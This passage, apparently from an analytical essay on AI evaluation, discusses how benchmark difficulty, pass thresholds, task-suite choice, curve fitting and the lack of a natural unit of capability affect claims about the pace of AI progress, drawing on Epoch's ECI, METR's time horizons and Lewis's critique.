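A benchmark's problems can also be too similar in difficulty. If they are all slightly too hard for today's best model, scores will stay near zero for a while and then rise quickly, as ARC-AGI's steep slope illustrates. The index can correct for this if it estimates the slope well. Ho and colleagues warn that the difficulty of new benchmarks is the hardest to estimate, because few models have done well on them yet, and that it is probably overestimated.

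Thresholds have the opposite effect on demanding tasks, where they make progress look slower. If the slope is 0.1 and a model improves by 14 points a year, its success rate on a task it now passes half the time rises to 80% within a year. On a task with a threshold 42 points higher, the same improvement raises its success rate only from 1.5% to 5.7%. Judged tasks often have high thresholds, such as requiring work good enough to publish, so a slow rise in their pass rates is weak evidence of slow improvement.

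Errors in measuring the tasks seem to affect the estimated pace of progress less than the choice of tasks does, at least for time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertain human completion times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. But when METR changed its suite of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about 20%. METR (2026) describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the composition of the suite.

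Finally, the measures use different units. A new model's advance can be reported in index points, percentage points, doublings of the time horizon or reductions in loss, and each gives a different impression of its size. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. In minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined, but it accounted for about 1.3 of the nearly eight doublings since the first GPT-4.

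### Whether capability has a unit

Lewis argues that this problem has no solution at present, because AI capability has no natural unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that one point on a capability index is the same amount of improvement everywhere. Someone who gets six out of ten questions right in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better.

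Inferring capability from a score requires that the score measure some underlying trait, such as a tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly, and that this trait match what people mean by capability. Both relationships can be approximate for a ranking, but claims about speed require them to be precise enough that equal increases in the score are equal increases in capability. Lewis thinks no current measure comes close to that precision.

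The ECI has the same problem even though its scale comes from a statistical model, because the distances on that scale depend on the curve the model uses. The ECI uses a logistic curve, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. Other curves fit about as well. In a check by Ho and colleagues, cited by Lewis, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Choosing another curve would change the distances between some models, though Lewis accepts that the broad picture would stay the same.

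Lewis's more serious objection is that benchmarks change along with the models. Many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, the same year as reasoning models. In the ECI, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. The apparent acceleration that year could therefore come partly from testing models on skills they had just acquired.

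METR's time horizon may share the flaw. Its suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and Lewis finds that progress speeds up at about the point where models move from the short actions to the longer tasks. If so, acceleration in one of the two measures is not independent evidence of acceleration in the other. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, which is consistent with this explanation. Lewis acknowledges that the evidence is far from conclusive. Real acceleration could produce the same pattern, and old benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because most of the models tested on them score near the maximum.

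Epoch AI, by contrast, says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its index, and that a steeper trend means faster progress. The index does help predict a separate measure, models' time horizons. In Ho and colleagues' data, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. But a scale can predict well without having equal steps, and Lewis would reply that the index and time horizons have similar distortions.

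Many useful claims about the pace of progress do not need the index to have a fixed unit. Suppose one developer's models took six months to go from 150 to 160 and another's took nine. The first developer was faster over that stretch, and this remains true however the scale is relabelled, as long as the models stay in the same order. By contrast, the claim that a developer moved twice as fast from 160 to 170 as from 140 to 150 assumes that the two stretches represent equal amounts of progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic depends on the same kind of assumption. So does any claim that the best models as a group are accelerating, because the group passes each point on the scale only once and its speed can only be compared across different stretches.

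The index can also still forecast particular scores. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 174 should score about 35% on it, and a later model at 188 should score about 69%. Anyone can check that forecast against the actual score, even if nobody knows how much more capable the second model is in any deeper sense. The forecast assumes that the trend continues and that the benchmark resembles those used to build the index. The second assumption is much safer for a new coding test than for a collection of short stories.
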